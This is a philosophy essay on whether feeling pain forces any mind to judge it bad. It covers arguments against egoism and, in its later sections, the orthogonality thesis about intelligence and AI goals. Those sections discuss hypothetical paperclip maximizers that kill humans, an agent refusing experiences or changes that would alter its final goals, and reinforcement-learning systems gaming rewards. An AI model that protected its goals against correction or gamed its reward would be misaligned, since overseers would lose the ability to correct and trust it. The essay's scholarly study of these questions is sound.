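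Nagel argues against this second egoist in his earlier book *The Possibility of Altruism*. Ayars illustrates the argument in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons* with someone stepping on your broken toe. You would resent this as well as dislike it, and in resenting it you seem to assume that the other person has a reason to stop. If your pain gives him that reason, you should have one too when he is in pain.

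The egoist can avoid this argument's conclusion by giving up the resentment. In reply to Korsgaard's version of the argument, Rachels describes an egoist who thinks it would be good if the person hurting her toe stopped, because it is *her* toe. She could then regard him much as she would a horse standing on her foot. She would push him off and perhaps threaten him, but she couldn't complain that he had overlooked a reason to stop. Few people could keep up this attitude, but it is consistent.

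She may find it harder to explain why she should care so much more about herself. Sidgwick thought the explanation might be that the distinction between one person and another is real and fundamental. Rachels points out that men and women are also distinct, but this gives a man no reason to refuse to make sacrifices that benefit only women. In *Nothing matters in survival*, Rachels and Alter (2005) conclude that nothing about a person's continued existence justifies special concern for themselves. They reject several arguments against this view and appeal to its simplicity.

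So the egoist may have no good argument for her position. But she already accepts that her own pain gives her a reason, and she can say that anyone who wants her to accept more reasons should argue for them. Rachels tries to do so using only what she can learn from her own pain:

1. A person's most basic evidence that pain is bad is the experience of it.
2. In that experience, what seems bad is *this pain*, whether or not the person thinks of it as theirs.
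3. So the person has a reason to end the pain because this bad thing would then stop.
4. It would stop just as completely if someone else ended it.
5. So other people have a reason to end it too.

This argument improves on Nagel's because it doesn't require the egoist to look at her pain from outside. Its weak point is the third step, where the egoist can reply that she has a reason because something bad *for her* would stop, even if she wasn't thinking about herself at the time. Rachels would answer that she is adding something that isn't in her evidence. That seems fair, but her experience doesn't include anything about other people's reasons either.

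Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, later examined several arguments of this kind. He concluded that the argument from introspection provides some grounds for rejecting egoism, but that all the others "fail utterly". Sanford (2021), in *Discrediting Egoism*, thinks it is "quixotic at best" to try to refute egoism on its own terms, and instead collects widely shared judgments that make egoism look implausible.

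### Whether the line between people is arbitrary

Nagel was one of Hewitt's dissertation advisers, and some of what she says about other people's pain is close to his view. She thinks people in pain feel that anyone who can help ought to, other things being equal. She allows that people may report different things when they introspect, partly because of the theories they already hold.

Hewitt also argues that the felt badness of a pain is too simple to refer to any person or action. People feel pain long before they have any idea of doing something about it. They see that some actions are bad because they lead to pain only after learning what causes it. Someone who can prevent a burn therefore has a reason to, and a bystander may be better placed to do so than the person whose hand is about to touch the stove. She thinks that two people who are equally able to prevent the burn have equal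 reason to.

This explains how a feeling in one person could give another person a reason to act, which Nagel leaves unexplained. But the explanation depends on her theory of normative qualia. Without that theory, the egoist can still say that the burn's unpleasantness is bad only for the person who feels it.

Her argument about personal identity depends less on that theory. She borrows Parfit's thought experiment in which surgeons replace a few of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's cells at age thirty. In the next case they replace a few more, and in the last they replace all of them. Parfit clearly survives the first case and clearly doesn't survive the last, but there seems to be no number of replaced cells at which he stops existing. He concludes that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological connections that come in degrees.

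Suppose a future pain gives Parfit a reason to prevent it only if the pain will be his. Then either the patient's pain stops mattering to his decisions at an exact number of replaced cells, or it matters less with each cell replaced. Hewitt sees no evidence for an exact number. She thinks the gradual version is arbitrary because the badness is in the pain itself, and how much the patient's memories and desires resemble Parfit's is no more relevant to that badness than whether they wear the same colour of shirt.

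An egoist could accept the gradual version. Friendship also comes in degrees, and most people think they have stronger reasons to help close friends than acquaintances. The comparison with shirts will persuade only someone who already thinks memory and character make no difference to whose pain counts. The egoist could also avoid questions about identity over time by saying a pain is bad only for whoever feels it at that moment.

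But if she gives this second answer, she can no longer explain why tomorrow's toothache gives her a reason to see a dentist today. She would be much like Shemmer's young hiker, who doesn't care what happens to his later self, whereas most egoists think they have reasons to look after their own future. Hewitt's argument therefore goes beyond Nagel's, because the egoist must explain why she cares about her own future pain but not other people's pain, when she feels neither now. But it gives her no reason to care about other people's pain if she is willing to stop caring about her own future.

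(Hewitt doesn't think everyone must worry about everyone's pain all the time. Nobody could, and people may do more good by concentrating on those they can help best.)

### Sinhababu's Universality Argument

Sinhababu has also tried to show that pleasure and pain have the same value for everyone, without relying on the reliability of introspection. Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, calls this the Universality Argument:

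1. Something is good if and only if it should please all possible moral perceivers.
2. Something should please a perceiver if and only if it makes that perceiver's pleasure accurate.
3. Something makes pleasure accurate for all perceivers if and only if it is pleasure.
4. So something is good if and only if it is pleasure.

A "moral perceiver" is any possible being that can feel pleasure or displeasure and takes these feelings to be about objective features of the world. Being pleased by something here means having a pleasant feeling about it, such as hope or delight. The corresponding argument for displeasure says that something is bad if and only if it should displease everyone, and concludes that badness is displeasure. If the argument works, every possible moral perceiver should feel bad about a stranger's burn.

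The first premise is a definition, but it doesn't say what should please everyone, so someone who says that famine is good is mistaken but not incoherent. This lets Sinhababu avoid the problem that Moore's open question raised for Hewitt. The second premise treats feelings as a kind of perception. Sinhababu thinks a person who is delighted by a famine isn't feeling as they should, just as someone who sees a triangle as a trapezoid isn't seeing as they should.

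The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, which says what makes a feeling accurate. Sinhababu points out that some things represent other things by resembling them. A good portrait looks like the sitter, and "vroom" is a better imitation of a car than "oink". Empathy is accurate when the empathizer feels the way the other person does. He argues that hope, which is pleasant, is accurate about pleasure in the same way, and that horror, which is unpleasant, is accurate about displeasure. If two burns feel the same, the horror someone feels about them resembles both equally, so it is equally accurate no matter whose burns they are.

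But many representations, such as a smoke alarm going off, can be accurate without resembling what they represent. Sinhababu accepts something similar for colour. If aliens experience lemons the way we experience purple things, their experience and ours may both be accurate, because each reliably responds to the same feature of the lemon. He rejects this kind of standard for moral feelings because it would make different feelings accurate for different creatures. If aliens say that famine is good, he thinks they are disagreeing with us, and we can't both be right. He concludes that likeness is the simplest standard that is the same for everyone, and perhaps the only one that fits a naturalistic view of the world.

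This supports the third premise only if some standard is the same for everyone, and a nihilist thinks there is none. He can agree that hope and pleasure are alike in being pleasant and still deny that this makes hope accurate about anything.

The egoist has a different objection, which concerns a rule Sinhababu rejects. On this rule, each pleasure is accurate only about itself. Sinhababu says the rule may be simpler than his own, but he rejects it because it leads to a form of egoism and so is not universal. The egoist can reply that this rule also applies to everyone in the same way. She and Sinhababu disagree about whether morality has to be universal in the stronger sense that everyone should have the same feelings about the same pains.

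Resemblance might even support her. The philosopher Emad Atiq raises an objection to Colin Marshall, who also thinks that compassion is accurate because it resembles another person's pain. Suppose a bystander is distressed at the sight of someone's burned hand and looks away to relieve her distress. She is averse to her own distress, just as he is averse to his own pain. Her state resembles his quite closely, even though she has done nothing for him.

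Horror is also unpleasant, so on Sinhababu's theory it is itself bad. If a nurse felt as terrible as each of her burn patients, her feelings would be very accurate, but they would add to the displeasure in the world and might make her less useful to the patients. Sinhababu could reply that accuracy comes in degrees and that mild concern is accurate enough for most purposes. Saying that she should feel something that would be bad for her to feel is not contradictory, because "should" here means only that the feeling is accurate, but a clear-thinking mind might then wonder why it ought to care.

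### What the indifferent person might not know

In a passage Atiq quotes, Street says the "Holy Grail" of secular metaethics would be an account of exactly what mistake people make when they think about the suffering of others and see it as counting for nothing. In *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, Atiq proposes that such people lack a certain kind of knowledge.

Atiq, following Bertrand Russell, thinks that direct awareness of a thing is itself a kind of knowledge, which no amount of knowledge *about* the thing can replace. Anyone who has burned a hand knows roughly what other people's burns are like, but has never been directly aware of another person's pain.

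Suppose Anna became directly aware of Tom's headache and of his felt aversion to it. Atiq argues that nothing in these feelings would mark them as Tom's, just as people find nothing in their own headaches that marks them as theirs. Anna would simply feel a pain and an aversion to it, so she would be averse to Tom's pain and have at least some motivation to relieve it. If this is right, nobody could have full knowledge by acquaintance of another person's suffering and be wholly indifferent to it.

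Atiq mentions a real case that comes close. Krista and Tatiana are conjoined twins whose brains are linked by a bridge of tissue, and each seems to have some access to the other's experiences. After the twins fell while sledging, Krista said she had felt her sister's pain but that it didn't hurt her. Their mother said both had cried. Krista may have been aware of the pain without minding it, or the link may have carried only part of the experience. Atiq isn't sure how to interpret the case.

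If Krista was aware of the pain but not of the aversion, she isn't a counterexample, because Atiq's argument requires awareness of both. But this shows how much the argument depends on the aversion. Anna wants Tom's headache to stop because the thought experiment has given her that desire. An egoist would expect her to mind a headache she can feel, and can still ask why she should mind one she can't.

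Atiq accepts that this kind of knowledge may be impossible to get. He thinks its absence can still explain people's indifference, just as a mathematician might fail to win a prize because the theorem he was trying to prove is false. But kind people lack the knowledge too, so its absence can't explain why they care and others don't.

He therefore adds an account of empathy. Empathic distress is the closest anyone can get to feeling another person's pain, and it is hard to bear. Someone who took a pill to get rid of the distress but left the other person in pain would be a little like someone who refuses to believe bad news. Staying aware of the pain and trying to relieve it shows intellectual courage. This account describes some people who look away well, but it doesn't apply to a person who feels no distress.

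### The sadist who knows

A torturer who once had a tooth drilled without anaesthetic might remember it vividly and think it was very bad for him. He might use the memory to decide where to drill his victims' teeth, and lose interest if they stopped suffering.

He might agree that the victim's pain is impersonally bad and enjoy it partly for that reason. In that case he has made the judgment Nagel thinks he should make, and the problem is what he wants. Or he might say that the pain is terrible for the victim but gives *him* no reason to stop. Then he is a consistent egoist who enjoys another person's pain. He can hold this view without being confused about how the drilling feels, and he probably understands that better than most people who would be horrified by it.

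Sinhababu would say the torturer's delight is inaccurate, because the delight is pleasant and the suffering it is about is not. He allows that pleasure at someone's suffering can be pleasure at justice, but this torturer doesn't think his victims deserve to suffer. Sinhababu also suggests psychopaths lack the feelings needed to acquire moral concepts. As evidence, he quotes a man who called his mother the most beautiful person in the world and, a few sentences later, a bitch. But many people with ordinary feelings are just as inconsistent about their mothers. The torturer has also felt plenty of displeasure, so he should have no difficulty acquiring a concept of badness from it.

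Atiq can say that the torturer, however good his memory, has never been directly aware of *this victim's* pain. If their nervous systems were connected, he would feel the drill and the victim's aversion to it, and he might well stop. But Atiq's argument guarantees only some motivation, so the torturer might also endure the pain and continue. Or he might disconnect himself. Atiq would call this a failure of intellectual courage, because it sacrifices knowledge for comfort, but the torturer may not value that knowledge. Without the connection, he doesn't even show that vice, since he watches the victim's face more closely than a kind person could bear to.

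By the same reasoning, if the victim became directly aware of the torturer's desire to hurt him, he would acquire some desire to be hurt. Atiq considers a similar worry, that someone directly aware of everyone's desires would share the cruel ones. He replies that other people's needs would outweigh the cruel desires, and that such desires probably depend on ignorance of what the victims suffer. The reply about ignorance is least convincing for a sadist who chose his methods because he remembers how they feel.

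Hewitt would say that the victim's agony gives the torturer a reason to stop, regardless of what he wants. Bernard Williams, a critic of this idea, held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what he already cares about. Hewitt rejects this requirement, but accepts that there could be someone whose existing concerns would never lead him to care about others' suffering. So even if she is right about the torturer's reasons, he could remember exactly how the drill felt, deliberate soundly, and still switch it on again.

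## Intelligent minds with other goals

The torturer who remembers the drill and switches it on again is human, with nerves that work like his victim's, and most people who knew what he knows would stop. Other minds might be much less like ours. If every mind that thinks clearly sees that pain is bad, and that judgment moves it to act, then we might expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to oppose suffering, whatever it wanted at first. Many people who write about artificial intelligence reject this idea because they accept the orthogonality thesis.

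### What the thesis claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis, calling intelligence and final goals "orthogonal" because they can vary independently (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which has since become the standard example.

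Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He does not include wisdom, or any ability to recognise what is worth wanting. Parfit's man who ignores agony on future Tuesdays could be intelligent in this sense, so Bostrom does not need to decide whether the man is irrational.

The Humean theory of motivation would support the thesis, because it implies that beliefs alone can't give a mind a new goal, whatever it learns. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A mind might have a desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do. It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that would move it. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires, yet still be very good at bringing about a particular result.

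Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. But a mind could predict and plan very well without being able to understand these facts. It might know exactly what a burn does to a person and still be unable to see that the burn is bad.

This makes the thesis easier to defend but less relevant to the claim that pain forces a judgment. That claim is about minds that feel pain and think clearly, and thinking clearly may take more than skill at planning. Someone could accept everything Bostrom says and still hold that a mind which felt a burn and did not judge it bad would be failing to recognize that the pain was bad, however well it planned.

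Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis but admits that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that took twenty years to check what its goal was could not function. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals, but only that high intelligence constrains the goals of agents people could actually build very little. Indifference to suffering is simple and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence, so his exclusions don't rule it out.

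The agent's surroundings may also matter. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong thesis, on which almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in any environment, from a weak one, on which they can go together in some environment. The mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates why this matters in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where he imagines that a more powerful machine kidnaps a paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips. The maximizer works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal, even though nobody has persuaded it that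 ecosystems are more important.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gives a different strong version in *Orthogonality Thesis*. He claims that an intelligent agent faces no special difficulty in pursuing a goal beyond that of working out how to achieve it. Suppose aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would easily think of ways to make a lot of them. This shows that ordinary intelligence can serve a pointless goal. But we would be making paperclips for the money, so the example doesn't show that a mind could want them for their own sake and go on wanting them after thinking about it.

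*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes some people for arguing that such minds are possible and then writing as if they were likely. That is a reasonable objection to predictions, and Bostrom says in a note that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible. But the claim that pain forces any mind to judge it bad is also about what is possible. One possible mind that felt pain, thought clearly and did not judge the pain bad would refute it, however unlikely anyone was to build one.

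### The argument that intelligence would lead to morality

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a blog post, sets out the opposing case. The blogger gives the thesis about a 50 percent chance of being true. Applied to pain, the argument against it is roughly this:

1. Pain is objectively bad.
2. Reasoning can discover that it is.
3. A mind vastly more intelligent than any human would therefore discover it.
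4. A fully rational mind that discovered it would act on it.
5. So a mind of this kind would try to prevent pain, whatever goal it started with.

The blogger thinks it is misleading to reply that we can easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer. We can also imagine a mind that is brilliant at everything except biology and denies evolution, but we would still expect a brilliant mind to get evolution right. We would also expect it to know calculus and to know that there are no married bachelors, and these are not facts about physical objects. If it can discover such facts, the blogger sees no reason why it should miss the moral ones.

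But people who are wrong about other facts can usually discover their mistake. Someone who denies evolution will make bad predictions about fossils, and someone who believes in married bachelors has contradicted himself. A mind that thought pain was neutral could still predict how people in pain behave, and it would not contradict itself unless something like Hewitt's definition of badness is correct. It might therefore become more and more intelligent without ever discovering its mistake.

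Defenders of orthogonality object to different steps of the argument. An error theorist denies that pain is objectively bad, and Häggström is also very sceptical about moral realism. He points out that the argument depends on three disputed views all being true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that whoever knows them must act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it were true, he writes, we would live in a beautifully benign universe, whose laws allowed intelligence to develop and guaranteed that enough of it would strive for the good.

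Bostrom can accept that pain is objectively bad. He can say that a mind might be superb at planning and still fail to discover this, or might discover it but want something else more.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, concentrates on the step from discovering that something is bad to acting on it. That step seems to follow from a strong form of motivational internalism, on which nobody can sincerely make a moral judgment without being motivated by it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics favoured moral realism and 41 percent favoured internalism. (Fewer presumably hold both, since Dung thinks that realists are more likely than other philosophers to reject internalism.)

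Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and argues that a machine could still say "killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips. Some people talk expertly about morality but don't care about it, and internalists say these people aren't making real moral judgments. They could say the same about the machine, but that wouldn't stop it from killing people.

If judging pain bad requires some motivation against it, then a mind that always knows which experiences people call bad, but doesn't care, has not judged any of them bad. The fourth step is then safe, but the third becomes harder to defend. To show that every highly intelligent mind would judge pain bad, the blogger would have to show that intelligence gives a mind new motives as well as new information.

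Häggström describes why an intelligent machine might not change its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for "better" is the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should nearly always keep its current goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximizer, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later concedes that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal of this kind, which his opponents deny.

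Armstrong leaves moral realism aside and argues against the conclusion directly. If all superintelligent machines ended up with the same few goals, this would happen even when their designers knew about it and tried everything to prevent it. He also imagines an Oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. People could connect it to a simpler machine with any goal they liked, which would use the Oracle to predict the result of each possible action and choose the one that served its goal best. Together the two machines would be a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who denies orthogonality has to say that nobody could build the Oracle.

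This argument is strong if intelligence is skill at prediction and planning, because it is hard to see why only kind agents could predict accurately. We learn less from it about pain, because both machines could be superintelligent without ever feeling anything, including the pain that is supposed to force a mind to judge it bad.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The best-known objection to how people use the thesis is that they use "intelligence" in two different senses. According to Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, writers who warn that machines may outwit us mean *general* intelligence, which covers everything humans can think about. When the same writers say that intelligence can be combined with any goal, they mean only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental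 intelligence, but general intelligence includes the ability to think about one's goals and change them. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that winning is not the point and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. Defenders of orthogonality expect it to work out that it could win more often by killing all humans. Yet they apparently don't expect it to realise that "stabbing the human hurts them, and should thus be avoided". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first realisation but not the second.

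Häggström replies that a mind may be able to consider a thought without being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and would reject the idea *because* the machine was intelligent. If it also rejects a moral thought, that thought may be false, at least as the machine uses words like "better".

The thought about stabbing combines the claim that stabbing people hurts them with the claim that a superintelligence should therefore avoid stabbing them. A superintelligence would certainly know the first, but the second is in dispute, and we can't settle it by stipulating that the machine is intelligent in the general sense. If the second claim is true and reasoning can establish it, Müller and Cannon are right to expect the machine to find it. But a nihilist can accept everything they say about general intelligence and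 expect the machine to become a nihilist.

Dung also replies that the thesis is about goals, not skill in moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what people ought to do, but if it wanted only paperclips, it would have no motive to follow its own advice. Dung considers the objection that humans often revise their final goals. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers give up food for a cause, although they presumably still feel hungry. His other suggestion, that machines and humans may differ in this respect, is safer.

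The philosopher Peter Railton thinks intelligence and morality may be more deeply connected than this. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he proposes that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations have a common root, so removing one ability would damage the other. He cites research showing that psychopaths, despite their reputation for being cold and brilliant, have serious deficits in attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing harm to themselves as well as to others.

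Railton accepts that "Machiavellian" people can be clever and successful, but he thinks they take advantage of communities they could not have built. In experiments on trust, people with this personality are more likely to choose the selfish strategy that economists call rational. No known human community behaves that way as a rule, and the communities that achieve most together are the furthest from it. Railton expects something similar of machines, and points out that self-driving cars would learn much faster if they shared their data than if each used it to gain an advantage over the others.

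The evidence about psychopaths is useful, but all of it comes from human brains, in which a single disorder might impair both abilities without either depending on the other. The point about communities shows that intelligent agents have good reason to cooperate, but a paperclip maximizer could agree and cooperate until it no longer needed anyone's help. Dung adds that even if moral learning and other learning usually go together, this makes an immoral superintelligence unlikely but not impossible. He also thinks Railton's argument is about moral abilities and leaves open what the machine would want.

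Railton's proposal does not depend on pain either. He thinks that artificial agents could keep agreements and give weight to other people's interests without feeling anything, as governments and corporations already do without a unified consciousness. If he is right, a machine might learn to avoid causing suffering in much the same way as it learned to drive. That would be good news, but the machine would not have learned that suffering is bad by feeling it.

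### Pearce's distinction

The philosopher David Pearce, who campaigns to abolish suffering through biotechnology, thinks the answer may depend on whether a mind can feel. In an online discussion of the orthogonality thesis, he suggested treating minds with a "pain-pleasure axis" separately from imaginary paperclip maximizers. He thinks there is a strong case that rational minds that can feel would gradually eliminate their own suffering and everyone else's. He struggles to make sense of a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, but grants that if there could be one, the thesis is most likely true.

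Pearce also thinks a superintelligence would have to know what experiences are like. In his view, nobody fully understands bats without knowing what it is like to navigate by echoes, and anyone who is not deeply disturbed by torture has not understood it. So if a paperclip maximizer that had never felt anything somehow discovered agony, he thinks it would have learned something momentous about the world, and he finds it hard to believe that its goals would stay the same.

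Yudkowsky answered him in the same discussion. He thinks a machine could learn everything about pain that helps predict or control events just by representing how people's brains work. That would include why people in pain write essays about how awful it is. In his view, happiness seems compelling to us because of how our brains represent their own instructions to pursue it, and a machine could read those instructions without following them. He added that if understanding a feeling meant being moved by it, nobody could understand a creature that felt driven to make paperclips without wanting to make paperclips too.

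Pearce can reply that any pleasure such a creature got from paperclips would be ordinary pleasure, which has no special connection with paperclips. That seems fair about pleasure, but he and Yudkowsky also use "understand" in different senses. Yudkowsky means being able to predict and explain something, and Pearce means knowing what it is like. A doctor who has never felt pain might understand it very well in Yudkowsky's sense and not at all in Pearce's. Even if Pearce's sense is more important, he still has to show that anyone who understands agony in this way must want to prevent it, and the torturer who remembers the drill seems to understand agony without wanting to prevent it.

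Pearce's distinction is useful, but there is more than one kind of feeling mind, and some might feel pain yet be guided mainly by something other than pain.

### A mind that never feels

The clearest example is a paperclip maximizer that predicts how many paperclips each action will lead to and takes the action that leads to the most. It can do this without enjoying paperclips or suffering when it has none.

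*Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, by Jonatas, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, tries to show that superintelligent minds would agree about value. Jonatas points out that we might be living in a simulation and be wrong about almost everything outside our own minds, but we can't be wrong that our good and bad feelings exist. He thinks we feel their goodness and badness just as directly. He infers that these are the only values with a proper justification, and that intelligent beings would recognise this. He also thinks they would see that the boundary between people is an illusion, and therefore count everyone's feelings equally.

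When a commenter named Carl pressed him, Jonatas admitted that people could build machines that had no good or bad feelings. Such machines would have to observe living creatures and their culture to infer that these feelings exist, or perhaps deduce it from scratch. If they couldn't, he wrote, they might reject moral realism.

This is a large concession, because his argument relied on the certainty that comes from feeling. A machine that never feels pain has only what people say about it. It would learn that nearly everyone who has been burned calls the burn bad. But it would also know Street's evolutionary explanation of why people hate injuries, which would lead it to expect the same reports whether or not pain is bad. Someone with a burned hand might reply that the badness is obvious to them anyway, but the machine can't, so it could reasonably conclude only that humans have a strong and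 understandable aversion to pain.

The blogger has three answers to the worry that an AI might not be conscious. The first is that a machine clever enough to threaten the world might have to be conscious. This is possible, but it depends on disputed theories of consciousness, and a conscious machine might still feel nothing good or bad. The second is that the machine might work out that some experiences are desirable without having any experiences itself. The third is that it would try to find out for itself, just as we would probably want to try "shmeasure" if aliens kept telling us it was the only good thing in the universe.

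We would try shmeasure because we already want good experiences. A paperclip maximizer would ask whether learning to feel pleasure and pain would lead to more paperclips. If Pearce is right that the experience would change its goals, it has a good reason to refuse. A parent might similarly refuse a drug that promised great wisdom but would make them stop caring about their children. Bostrom argues more generally that agents usually have reason to protect their final goals, since they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later.

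So philosophers who think that we know the badness of pain *only* by feeling it should not expect every intelligent mind to agree that pain is bad. A mind that never feels lacks the evidence. Its indifference does not refute the claim that pain forces a judgment on those who feel it, but it does count against the idea that intelligence alone would bring all minds to the same view. (Sinhababu's Universality Argument doesn't help here, because it concerns only beings that can feel pleasure or displeasure.)

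They could say instead that reasoning alone can establish that pain is bad. Every mind, including the paperclip maximizer, might then agree. But feeling a burn would no longer settle the question, and the machine would have to choose between arguments that have divided philosophers since the Stoics.

### A mind that feels and wants something else

Suppose someone gives the paperclip maximizer a sense of pain. When its arm touches hot metal, it feels what a person feels, but it still wants paperclips more than anything else.

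On several accounts of unpleasantness, a paperclip-making machine that feels unpleasant pain can't want *only* paperclips. Desire theorists think a burn would be unpleasant only if the machine wanted the sensation to stop, and Mørch thinks that pain, by its nature, makes whoever feels it try to avoid it. If either is right, the machine has at least one motive besides making paperclips. This would be an exception to the orthogonality thesis if the thesis means that a mind that feels unpleasant pain could have any single goal and no other. The exception would be small, though, because the desire to escape a burn might be much weaker than the desire for paperclips.

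The machine might hold its arm against the metal all day if that kept the factory running. It could agree that the burn was bad for it and gave it some reason to move the arm, but still conclude that making paperclips was worth the burn. People often reason this way about marathons and dental work, and Häggström mentions an addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin. The addict may understand what suffering is like and still want heroin more than he wants to prevent suffering.

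The claim that feeling pain forces any mind to judge it bad is therefore compatible with most of what Bostrom says. Even if every mind that felt a burn judged it bad, those minds might still have very different final goals. To reach the blogger's conclusion, we would also have to show that the judgment outweighs everything else they want and extends to pain they do not feel.

A machine could also contain pain without being guided by it. To predict what people will do, a superintelligence might build models of them so detailed that the models could suffer. The part of the machine that makes plans would treat this suffering as information, without being moved to stop it. One of Janet's patients described a similar separation when speaking of "a pain that did not reach the soul".

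Someone who thinks that pain forces any mind to judge it bad could say that the planner is not a counterexample because it has not felt the pain. That seems right, but we would then need to know what would make the pain the planner's own. If the pain would have to move the planner to stop it, then no mind could feel pain and be unmoved, but this would be true only by definition. A better answer would say what connects a pain to a mind without mentioning what the mind then does.

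### A mind whose feelings steer its goals

Humans and other animals come closest to the kind of mind Pearce is most hopeful about. They learn to want things partly because those things feel good, and to avoid things that hurt. The blogger argues that all clever people care about their own suffering, even though some don't care about others.

Clever people are weak evidence about *all* minds, because the ones we know of are all human. Bostrom points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, yet their brains were nearly identical compared with the full range of possible minds. We don't need a survey, though, to know that a mind guided by pleasure and pain will tend to avoid what hurts it, whether it is a human or a machine. But a newborn does that too, and avoiding pain is not the same as judging it bad.

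Minds of this kind could still want very different things. Pearce himself describes how someone might turn a human into a paperclip fanatic, with electrodes in the brain's reward centres, conditioning, and perhaps the promise of a paperclip-maker's paradise. The fanatic would enjoy paperclips as other people enjoy company, and could still agree with everyone else that the pain of a burn is bad. Jonatas would call this only a difference in taste, because the satisfaction is what matters. Carl objects that people also want things they will never experience, such as being remembered after they die. Jonatas treats wanting such things for their own sake as an error, but Carl sees no reason for people to accept that standard and give up what they care about.

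A mind guided by its feelings could also deal with its own pain by removing its ability to feel pain. This would be sensible if it had other ways of noticing injuries. It need not do anything about the pain of others, and afterwards it would have no new pain to remind it what theirs is like.

Pearce's case for universal compassion therefore depends on what he calls the egocentric illusion, in which each of us seems to be the centre of the universe. He thinks a superintelligence would see through this illusion as easily as we see that the sun does not go round the earth. It would take in every point of view and weigh them all impartially. On his view, psychopaths misunderstand the world because they are especially prone to the illusion.

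A superintelligence would not make the mistake of believing that it is the centre of the universe, but an egoist of Sidgwick's more careful kind doesn't make it either. She knows that other people's pain is as real as hers, and says only that hers gives her reasons that theirs does not. If she took in every point of view, she would learn a great deal about how other people suffer, and Pearce may be right that few minds could know so much and not care. But this knowledge would not itself show that she had made a mistake, so he would still need one of the arguments against egoism.

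### AI systems today

Dung thinks that AI research provides some evidence for orthogonality. Developers train most leading systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward they specify. According to Dung, they can train a system to excel at obtaining almost any reward, however pointless. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by circling endlessly instead of playing as their designers intended. If a system's goal is whatever its behaviour reliably aims at, then skill and goals seem to vary independently in these cases. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks whatever reward it was trained on, which is what matters most for a general intelligence.

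Many of these systems will also say that suffering is bad. The blogger mentions that GPT-4, an early model by current standards, could talk about morality as coherently as about anything else. But developers train language models on human writing, in which people often say that suffering is bad, so a model could learn to say it whether or not it felt anything. Similarly, Railton gives the example of a program that might correctly translate a line of French poetry as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than "Where are the snows of previous years?" without feeling any nostalgia.
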